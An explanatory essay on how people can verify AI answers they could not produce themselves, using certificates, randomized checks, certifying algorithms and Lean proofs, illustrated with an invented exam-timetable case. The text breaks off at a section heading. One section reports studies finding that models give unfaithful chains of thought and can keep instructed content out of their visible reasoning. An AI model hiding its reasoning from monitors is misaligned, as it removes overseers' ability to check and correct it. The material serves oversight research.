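# Verifiable justifications: how people can rule on AI answers they could not have produced

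## Ruling on a case one could not have solved

A verifiable justification is material that an AI model offers to support an answer and that a person can test without trusting the model. Such justifications matter because AI models now answer questions that the people relying on them could not, yet in many settings a person must still accept or reject the answer. Scalable oversight, the study of how weaker overseers can supervise stronger AI systems, addresses this problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires oversight to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. But the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects that people will often be unable to judge efficiently whether a superhuman system has behaved well, or whether a justification it offers is valid.

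Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of the problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful party makes a claim and a weak party decides what to check before accepting it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this arrangement to a language model and a human reviewer who tires and makes mistakes.

### An invented case

A school district asks its exam board for permission to spread this year's exams over twelve days. The rules allow ten, with two sessions a day, and the district's planners have found no way to fit 214 exams into 20 sessions without giving some candidate two exams at once. The board uses a cheap AI model for routine requests, but it cannot settle this one and passes it to a stronger, more expensive model, which answers that ten days are enough. An official now has one afternoon to rule on the request,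 and cannot check all of the roughly 10^278 ways to distribute 214 exams over 20 sessions in that time.

The official is the judge, the person who must rule. In some experiments a weaker model takes that person's place, and complexity theory calls the judge a verifier. The stronger model is the prover. The claim is the exact statement the judge must rule on, here that all 214 exams fit into 20 sessions with no candidate due in two exams at once. If the official accepts this claim when it is false, that is a false acceptance, and some candidates will have to miss an exam in June. If the official rejects it when it is true, that is a false rejection, and the board pays for two days of halls and invigilators it didn't need. A rejection means only that the model has not shown the claim to be true, so it does not commit the official to the opposite claim.

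Accepting false claims and rejecting true ones need to be counted separately, because a judge can avoid either error entirely by accepting everything or rejecting everything. A single accuracy figure combines the two errors, so if 95 of every 100 claims are true, a judge who accepts them all scores 95% while letting through every false claim.

Zhang and colleagues point out that each further check is another chance to catch a false claim but also another chance for a true one to fail. Suppose the official wrongly fails a sound item once in 50 checks, independently each time, and rejects the claim at the first failure. Over ten checks, the official will reject about 18% of true claims. Running out of time can also lead to the rejection of true claims, because the procedure that Zhang and colleagues propose rejects any claim whose review reaches no verdict within its budget. They therefore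 set one target for false acceptance and another for false rejection, and ask which lengths of review meet both.

### Four things a model might hand over

An explanation is an account of how or why the prover reached its answer. The stronger model might write that it placed the exams with the most shared candidates first, then swapped sessions until no clash remained. An official who knows timetabling would agree that this is a sensible method, but a model that had applied it badly could write the same explanation.

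Evidence is a fact that makes the claim more likely. For example, the district may have held 209 exams in ten days last year. The official can confirm this in the board's archive without trusting the model. She still won't know whether this year's exams fit, because the candidates chose different combinations of subjects.

A justification gives the judge something to check, and the result bears on the claim itself. For example, the model could provide a clash-free placement of the 31 exams that overlap heavily with others, along with the fact that each of the remaining 183 shares candidates with at most 19 other exams. Those 183 can then be added one at a time, because the exams that overlap with any one of them occupy at most 19 of the 20 sessions, leaving at least one free. The official can check the 31 placements, count the overlaps from the enrolment list and follow the last step on paper.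 These checks prove the claim even though no full timetable exists yet.

The simplest form of justification is a certificate, which is data that lets a simple, fixed procedure confirm the claim. Here, the certificate is the finished timetable. The official lists the sessions of each candidate's exams and checks whether any session appears twice. A spreadsheet does this in seconds, and the person running it doesn't need to understand timetabling, provided the enrolment list comes from the board's own records and not from the model.

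### Why the model's own account does not suffice

People usually get an explanation from a model, often a chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working towards an answer. If that text faithfully recorded what led to the answer, a judge could at least check it for mistakes, but often it does not. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers found that frontier models contradicted themselves, such as by answering "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". The paper also reports cases where the written reasoning left out important parts of the model's decision.

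How much an answer depends on the written steps varies with the model and the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 frontier models on judging the sentiment of reviews and on school mathematics. In general-purpose models, a written step was necessary to the answer less than 18% of the time. In versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, the figure was 91–93% on mathematics but only 36–40% on sentiment. *Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, also reports that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than others in one comparison, though it covered only three models and one kind of misleading hint. A judge looking at a single answer cannot tell whether the answer depended on the steps shown.

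Frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that take strong contest students about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models tested had reached problems that take about 6 minutes.

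Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had put the figure at about three minutes and projected 25 minutes by 2030. If the two scales are comparable, models passed 25 minutes roughly four years early. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing out their reasoning, so the trend will probably continue as models improve.

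UK AISI's researchers also told models to keep particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not measure how often models do this unprompted. So an official who asks the stronger model how it settled the timetable may get a true account, a partial one, or a plausible story about a computation the model never wrote down.

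### Verifying the answer instead

For a single decision, faithfulness may be the wrong thing to ask for. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In its main example, a person given only a model's answer that a maze has a way through must solve the maze or trust the model blindly. If the model draws the path, the person can trace it in moments and confirm the answer, regardless of how the model found it. A printout of every weight in a large linear model would be entirely faithful but useless for checking an answer.

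Two explanations can take the same form even though only one lets the reader confirm the answer. For example, a model asked where Einstein was born can highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, and the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. A model can also highlight "the special effects wowed me" to explain why it judged a film review favourable, but this does not let the reader confirm the judgment, because the rest of the review may be negative. In this case, the review ends by calling the film terrible.

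Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 comparisons from published experiments, showing whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone, which they call complementary performance. In the five comparisons where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the team did better. In 21 of the other 24 it did not, and in the remaining three it did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. This pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were published. Many of the failures come from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where nobody can verify the answer at the time of the decision and no explanation could have helped much.

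A check may also be able to confirm a claim but not refute it. If a proposed path through a maze is illegal, a legal one may still exist. Likewise, a clash in the model's timetable would give the official good reason to reject the claim as it stands, but the claim might still be true.

### Deference, the default

A judge with nothing to test defers to the model, accepting its answer because the model is usually right. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and conclude that relying on the AI is the proper policy even though it will occasionally be wrong. Deference also takes no time or skill. Every form of justification has to improve on deference, and some will not.

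Suppose the stronger model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. An official who always defers to it makes 50 false acceptances and no false rejections. Suppose a check would catch 40 of the 50 false claims but, through slips and misunderstandings, also lead the official to reject 57 true ones. False acceptances would drop to 10, but total errors would rise from 50 to 67. Leaving aside the official's time, the check is worth using only if a false acceptance does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false rejection (57 divided by 40). That is probably the case when a false acceptance means missed exams and a false rejection means renting a hall.

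Deference cannot separate a model's good answers from its bad ones. Fok and Weld note that a person who relies only on past performance can never make the team better than its stronger member. Verification can make the team better than either member, even when the model is poor. In another of their examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognise when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone then reaches 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and someone who is 50% accurate reaches 55%.

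Deference also requires a track record, which is likely to be thin for escalated cases. The cheap model has already dealt with the easy requests, so the stronger model's success on ordinary timetables is little evidence of how well it handles the requests that reach the official. To build a record on the hard ones, somebody would have to find the right answers another way.

In practice, people who appear to review an AI's answer may simply be deferring to it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Green, who argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps. Explanations can make this worse, since several studies that Fok and Weld collect found that merely showing people an explanation raised their trust in the AI's recommendation.

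### Two conditions

A justification improves on deference only if the judge can carry out the test it provides and a false claim is likely to fail that test.

Whether a judge can carry out the test depends as much on the judge's knowledge as on the material. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, separates bounded checks, which take less effort than doing the work, from unbounded ones, which require essentially the same competence as doing it. Deciding whether a growth process is exponential or logistic is an unbounded check, as is deciding whether a proof step is valid or merely plausible. Long before language models, psychologists who study groups identified a related condition. A correct answer wins over the group only if the members who could not solve the problem know enough to recognise the solution. The argument about 19 neighbours and 20 sessions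 is a justification only for an official who can follow it, while any other official who accepts it is treating it as an explanation and deferring.

The requirement that a false claim would probably fail the check is easier to overlook, because passing any check feels like progress. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser notices that a speaker named Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, which disproves the claim. Passed checks prove little if the model chose which entries to show, since it could have avoided the bad ones. If the organiser instead lists all the requirements in advance and draws one at random to compare with the original records, the chance of catching a faulty schedule is at least one divided by the number of requirements, regardless of the model's answers. With 500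 requirements and a single conflict, that chance is 1 in 500, so one pass is weak evidence, though Zhang and colleagues prove how such passes can add up to a guarantee. Their scheme gives no credit for questions that only ask the model to clarify something, however reassuring the replies.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* warns that stating what would prove a claim wrong becomes a formality if nobody checks it, and asks for a falsifier that still works when someone changes the case. The exam official can test this by moving one exam into a session where it clashes and seeing whether the spreadsheet flags the clash. The model's explanation that it placed the hardest exams first would read the same after the move, and so would last year's records.

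The two conditions often conflict. A false claim would often pass the tests a layperson can run, such as checking whether a cited document exists, and more searching tests tend to need an expert. Some hard problems do have easy checks, however. A clash-free timetable for 214 exams can be very hard to find, but a spreadsheet can check it in seconds. *Ascertaining Learning* therefore overgeneralizes when it argues that the tasks for which AI is most useful, including research-level argument and unfamiliar problems, are exactly the ones with no bounded check.

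## Deciding whether the answer can be checked more easily than it can be found

Before asking the stronger model for a justification, the official needs to know whether any justification could settle the question. A finished timetable settles the exam question, but for many other questions checking an answer is as hard as finding one, and for some it is harder.

### Three checks that cost less than the search

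Factoring is the standard example. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second. By hand, finding the factors of 8,633 takes 24 trial divisions if one works up through the primes, while confirming 89 × 97 takes one multiplication.

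Now suppose the exam board's van has to deliver papers to 40 schools in one round trip, and the model claims that a trip of under 300 km exists. There are about 10^46 possible trips. The certificate is a list of the schools in order, and the official checks it by ticking off each school once and adding up 40 distances. The list proves the claim as worded, but an official who had asked for the shortest possible trip would learn only that it is under 300 km.

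The third check accepts a small chance of error in return for speed. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two grids of n rows and n columns by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. Suppose a model claims that the product of A and B is C. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test in 1977 that avoids redoing the multiplication:

1. Draw a random column r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal chance.
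2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject the claim if the two resulting columns differ. Otherwise it passes this round.

Each round takes about 3n² multiplications, or three million when n is 1,000. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time. If C is wrong, it differs from the true product in at least one entry, in some column j. With the other entries of r held fixed, switching the jth entry between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two results, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two values.

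The bound of one half can be exact, as a small example shows. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model gives 51 as the last entry. Of the four possible columns r, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, twenty independent rounds take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and they let a wrong product through less than once in a million times. The official must draw r after the model has submitted C, because a model given r in advance could produce a wrong C that passes.

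### Programs that prove each answer

A certifying algorithm outputs a certificate with every answer, so the user does not have to trust the program. For example, a program might determine whether a set of exams fits into two sessions. If the exams fit, it prints the split. If they do not, it prints a ring with an odd number of exams, say five, in which each exam shares a candidate with the next and the last shares one with the first. Neighbours in the ring need different sessions, so the sessions would have to alternate all the way round, which is impossible with an odd number. An official can confirm the ring by checking that each of the five neighbouring pairs shares a candidate.

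This works because of a theorem that an odd ring exists whenever no split does. If the short checking procedure is correct, a bug in the program may leave the official without a usable answer, but it cannot make her accept a false one. She can treat a language model as another untrusted program.

Nobody knows an equivalent of the odd ring for 20 sessions. If the stronger model had answered that ten days are not enough, it might have been able to name 21 exams, every two of which share a candidate. The official could check all 210 pairs and be certain. But a timetable can be impossible even when no such group exists, and then the model might have no short proof to show her.

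### Showing a fault and showing that there is none

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by which answers have certificates. A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate whose length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. "Do these exams fit into 20 sessions?" is in NP. A question belongs to the class coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. "Is every round trip at least 300 km long?" is in coNP, since one shorter trip proves the answer is no.

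Many cases that reach a reviewer are about faults, and the presence of a fault can be much easier to check than its absence. A model can show that a program has a bug by supplying one input on which the program gives the wrong result, and the reviewer can run it to confirm. Showing that the program has no bug means accounting for every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, so a million passed tests leave almost all of them untried. A proof can cover them all, and a proof-checking program can confirm it, but nobody knows how to guarantee a short proof for every correct program.

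Rice's theorem shows that when there is no limit on how long programs may run, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in some specified way. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a version of the theorem both for tools that search for true statements about programs and for tools that only check statements supplied to them. It also shows that searching is harder in a precise sense. So checking can be easier than finding even when no general method exists for either.

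Some claims of absence have short certificates. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have known short certificates that prove a number has no divisors other than 1 and itself, and these can be checked without trying every possible divisor. An official who is told "there is none" should therefore still ask for a certificate, but should be less surprised if the model cannot supply one.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

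The way a timetable is checked shows that checking is quick, but it is only a conjecture that finding one must be hard. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer from scratch in time bounded by a fixed power of their size, and nobody has proved that P is smaller than NP. If the two were equal, every question with quickly checkable certificates would also be quickly solvable. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's release of solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026 brought nobody closer to settling whether they are equal.

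In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for believing that P and NP differ. First, many people have looked for a fast algorithm for the logic problem SAT and failed. Second, such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP. Gasarch finds the second reason more compelling and calls neither a proof.

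Even Freivalds' test is only known to be faster than the multiplication methods found so far. The same OpenAI release included a method that multiplies matrices in roughly n^2.25 steps, not far above the test's n², and nobody has ruled out a method that takes about n² steps.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture from 1999 about the difficulty of finding answers, was disproved later that month. It concerned 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this". Checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the list. The hypothesis held that finding one takes time 2^(cn) in the worst case for some fixed c above zero, so each extra variable multiplies the work by a constant factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm for which that factor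 shrinks towards 1 as n grows. OpenAI's model found a similar result independently, and both companies' proofs have machine-checked versions.

The refutation undermines many results of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard", though Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the problems may still be hard. It gives nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, the general form of the van's route, because translating a route problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also leaves P versus NP open, since the new running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n. It should, however, lower confidence in Gasarch's first reason, because decades of failed attempts had also counted as evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

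In practice, nothing changes yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The official's timetable has 4,280 variables, one for each pairing of an exam and a session. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he expects no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

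None of this undermines the official's spreadsheet check. If somebody proved that P equals NP with a practical algorithm, she could still check timetables as before, and she could also find them herself. Her review depends on timetables being easy to check, however hard they are for the model to find.

### From "easier to check" to "this person can judge"

The hopeful argument for human review is that checking an answer is easier than finding one, so a weaker judge is enough. The full argument needs five premises.

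1. If the answer is true, something exists that would show it to be true by a short check.
2. The model can find that thing and hand it over.
3. Checking it takes less work than solving the problem.
4. This particular judge can carry out the check.
5. What the check confirms is what the judge needed to know.

Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a short check, but claims that something is absent often don't, and forecasts and matters of taste usually don't.

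A model may also be right without having a justification that people can check. For example, it can correctly predict that a theorem is true, or that a program is safe, from its resemblance to others, and have no proof. This cannot happen when the answer is its own certificate, as a timetable is.

Checking an answer takes less work than finding it in many cases, but not in all. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

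The argument most often fails when it assumes that a person can do a check because it requires little computation. Complexity theory measures the steps a machine takes, and a laptop can easily do three million multiplications that would be impractical by hand. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about proofs: comparing two schedule entries is easy for a person, but verifying a long proof in one pass may exceed the reviewer's attention, knowledge or time. In their matrix example, five randomized checks keep both false acceptances and false rejections within target, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. They assumed the mental load of each check in that example and did not measure it in people.

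Experts run into the same limit. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step, but he then could not tell his adviser the idea behind it. His experience suggests that one can check steps without grasping the whole, which is encouraging for a lay judge, although Fortnow already had the training to follow the steps. He also gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs in his own field and trusted their authors and other readers instead.

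Finally, an answer can pass the check and still be inadequate. A timetable without clashes may give one candidate five exams in three days. If the board cares about that, the spreadsheet check covers only part of what the board needs to know.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the general claim that checking is easier than finding. People who study P versus NP repeatedly see that checking is easier because NP, by definition, contains only questions whose answers are quick to check. As a counterexample, Wentworth points out that writing a program that halts is trivial, while no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

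The objection also applies to ordinary life. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes most of the inefficiency in markets, in a broad sense, to the difficulty of verification. If checking were generally easy, he would expect far fewer unexploited improvements. He contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who is much more optimistic about checking delegated work.

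A judge does not have to handle every possible program. She can require the model to send a proof that its program halts, and reject any program whose proof she cannot follow. This puts the burden of proof on the model, which is more capable than she is. But she will also reject true claims that have no easy proof, and she could still be fooled by a proof that looks easy but contains a trick.

Others argue from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that auditors catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth's side replies that nobody expects reviewers and auditors to catch everything. A fair chance of catching each fault may be enough for delegated routine work, because a supplier who is often caught will lose the contract, but it is not enough when one missed fault would be a disaster.

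The two sides agree most about faults that somebody has already found. A security hole may take an expert weeks to discover, but once another model points it out, a judge can often confirm it by watching the attack succeed. Confirming holes this way, however many times, cannot show that none remain. And if some faults were too subtle for people to recognise even when shown them, few people would report one, so the lack of reported examples is only weak evidence that there are none.

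Wentworth is right about the general claim, and the replies do not really dispute it. They defend a narrower point, that a judge who may choose which claims to accept, and who can tolerate rejecting true ones, can often make checking an answer easier than finding it.

### Wei's conditions and two hard cases

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of a check closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Wei wants to predict which tasks AI will master through training, which needs millions of checks. An official who has an afternoon to decide one case needs only agreement on what counts as right, a check that can be finished in that time, and a result that closely matches the truth.

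People can easily overestimate how closely a check matches the truth. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that photos load and messages arrive, but not whether a stranger can read the messages. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases replaces much of the work of reading code. An exam board could likewise build its spreadsheet before the season starts.

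Research proposals do not meet the condition of agreement. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a model wrote proposals for AI safety research and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the preferences they held with strong confidence. On the remaining 92 pairs, the team estimates that a human researcher agrees with the label 77% of the time. The best model agreed 60% of the time, but with so few pairs the margin of error is around ten points, so its result is hard to distinguish from chance.

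Even the 77% figure measures agreement with colleagues, not accuracy, because nobody ran the proposed research to see which idea turned out better. A low score on TASTE could therefore mean that models judge research badly, that they judge it differently from people, or both. Nobody can tell which from labels based on opinions, and an official who has only two plausible proposals in front of her cannot tell either.

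Mathematics looks like the opposite case, since a proof is either valid or not. In early 2026, researchers used AI to screen 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the screening addressed 13 of them. Five solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight answers were already in the literature.

Even when a proof is valid, experts still have to check whether it answers the problem Erdős meant and whether somebody has already solved that problem. Jiang and colleagues stress that a proof-checking program can't settle either question, because a statement can be provable and still differ in meaning from its source. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Erdős problem 397, which an AI solved, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the mathematical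 olympiad.

### Sorting an incoming case

An official can sort most cases before seeing any justification by asking:

- Can I write the claim so that two informed people would agree on what would make it true? If not, no check will settle it.
- Does the claim say that something exists, or that nothing does? If something exists, the model should produce it. If nothing does, the model needs a proof or a special certificate, and without one the official can only look for counterexamples.
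- Could I carry out the check today, with the records and tools I have? Trying it on an old case with a known answer will show.
- If the claim were false, how likely is it that the check would fail? "Almost certainly" and "one time in 500" call for different rulings.
- If the check passes, what that I care about is still unsettled?

A case is checkable if the official can run a check that covers everything she needs to know and that a false claim would almost certainly fail. It is partly checkable if the check covers only some of the claim or catches only some false claims. It is not checkable if no check available before the decision would distinguish a true claim from a false one. Four claims that might reach the exam board show the difference.

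| Claim | What the official can ask for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 214 exams fit into 20 sessions | The timetable | Checkable |
| They do not fit into 18 sessions | 19 exams of which every two share a candidate, or a proof | Checkable if the model supplies one, otherwise partly |
| The marking software has no bugs | Results on past scripts with known marks | Partly checkable |
| This timetable will cause candidates the least stress | Nothing decisive before June | Not checkable |

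Rewording the claim can move a case up this scale. The official cannot easily confirm that a route is the shortest possible, but if the van's budget covers 300 km, she can ask for any route under that length. If the board agrees that the number of exams in a day is the part of stress it wants to control, "the least stress" could become "no candidate has more than two exams in a day", which the spreadsheet can check.

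## Using machine-checked proofs and confirming what they prove

Suppose the stronger model tells the official that nine days are too few because the 214 exams do not fit into 18 sessions. It cannot name 19 exams where every two share a candidate, so it has no short certificate. Its proof works through millions of cases, and nobody at the board could read it. A proof assistant is a program that can check such a proof if the model writes it in the program's language. Lean is the most popular proof assistant, and AI companies published Lean versions of many of the mathematical proofs their models found in 2026.

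### How Lean checks a proof

Work in Lean starts from a formal statement, a claim written in a language Lean can read. For the exam question, the file would list the 214 exams and every pair that shares a candidate. It would then define a clash-free timetable as a way of giving each exam a session number from 1 to 18 so that no listed pair shares a number. The formal statement would be that no clash-free timetable exists. Any term the file does not define has to come from a library, usually Mathlib, a large collection of mathematics that human experts have checked.

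Next, a person or a model writes the proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics, such as one that splits the problem into cases. Lean expands these commands into a proof term, a complete record of the argument. The kernel, a comparatively small program at the centre of Lean, then checks that every step in the record follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. It rejects the proof if any step fails.

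Most of Lean sits outside the kernel, and a bug in a tactic normally does no harm because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. This works like a certifying algorithm, with the proof term as the certificate. The official does not have to understand the proof, know how the model found it, or believe anything the model writes about it.

Specialists already rely on Lean in this way. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about quantum games in 2016 and left open a stronger version, which an OpenAI model later proved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the new proof was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", and expected to need some time to digest it. That is a reasonable first guess, but it is deference until somebody checks that the formal statement in the Lean code matches the theorem, because the kernel certifies only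 the formal statement.

### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, lists questions to ask before accepting a theorem because Lean checked it. The first is whether the statement in the code matches the statement in the paper. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

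This particular mistake could not lead a judge to accept a false claim, because no proof of the statement would get past the kernel. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. Suppose the official wants proof that an exam hall has enough seats, and the model submits this:

```
theorem hall_is_big_enough (seats candidates : ℕ) :
    seats - candidates ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The code compiles, and someone reading quickly would take it to mean that there are at least as many seats as candidates. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 200 − 300 is 0. The theorem therefore holds for a hall with 200 seats and 300 candidates, and for every other hall. The official needed `candidates ≤ seats`, with the real figures for each session. She could have found the fault without knowing this rule by asking someone to check whether the proof still went through with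 the numbers for a hall that was plainly too small.

A Lean expert can usually compare the two statements easily, but not always. Mathlib lacks some of the concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the statement that relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. An error in any definition the statement uses can change its meaning.

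The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines hold the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

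The existence of a proof is good evidence against some errors in the list. If a careless error had replaced one sporadic group with something else, the list would be missing a group, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But a proof doesn't protect against a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the kernel would still accept its proof.

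A formal statement can also be correct without being the claim that the judge has to rule on. OpenAI released 722 papers with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. For around 38 of those, Buzzard found that the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who took the presence of Lean code to mean that Lean had checked the main result would have been wrong about one time in eight.

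The main results of those 38 papers may well be true. People had not yet done the remaining checks, but Buzzard has no reason to expect them to fail. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers from the release, none of which had Lean code.

The work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture that OpenAI posted in December 2026 needs the same care. The conjecture rules out any space that has the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. One such space is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also claim, for instance, that infinitely many such spaces exist, and the check of a single example does not establish that.

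### How often formal statements go wrong

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. People often regard these benchmarks as reliable because the kernel checks every solution. The audit ran automatic checkers on 13 released versions of the collections, about 10,000 problems counting duplicates. The checkers raised 4,833 findings and, for 398 of them, produced a machine-checkable demonstration of the fault, such as specific values that make the supposed theorem false.

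Neither number is an error rate, because most of the findings are warnings that a statement contains a risky pattern, such as division by a quantity that might be zero. The same problem can also appear in several versions, and half of the 398 proven faults are assumptions written into a single benchmark. But the checkers cannot detect a statement that has no formal fault and yet means something different from the original problem. FormalMath, the largest collection, had 141 proven faults across 5,560 problems.

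The audit sorts faults by their source. Some arise when a person or model translates the problem into Lean, some when a program accepts and scores the proof, and some from neglect, such as when a new version of Mathlib changes a definition. A judge who must accept or reject a statement will mostly encounter faults in the translation and in the original problem.

| Fault | Example from the audit | Consequence |
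|---|---|---|
| Missing part | The problem asks for an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, and the Lean version has only the inequality | A proof settles half the question |
| Wrong range | "All positive integers" becomes all natural numbers, including 0 | The statement may be false at 0 |
| Impossible conditions | A number must have no smaller period, but the definition counts 0 as a period of everything | Nothing meets the conditions, so any conclusion follows |
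| Lean's arithmetic | 2 − 3 = 0 and 2/0 = 0 | A formula can change its meaning without any warning |
| Wrong original | The source gives a false formula for the solutions of an equation | A faithful translation is also false |

A model can easily prove a hard-looking theorem if the theorem's conditions are impossible to meet. If no number meets the conditions, then "every number that meets them has property X" is true for any X. A useful test is to ask the model for one example that meets all the conditions.

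A surprisingly short proof can also be a sign that the problem was misstated. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved a weaker version of Problem 124 in the database of Paul Erdős's problems than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formulation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Faults can make provers look worse as well as better. The auditors corrected 20 problems with proven faults by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the original versions, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. A model's failure to prove a formal statement therefore gives an official weak evidence against the claim until somebody has checked the translation.

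Language models can help to compare statements, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Both models tested were better at detecting missing conditions than changes of meaning in the Lean code. At these rates, a lay judge could use a model to choose which statements to send to an expert, but could not rely on its warnings to reject a statement. Newer models may be more precise.

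### The Yang–Mills review

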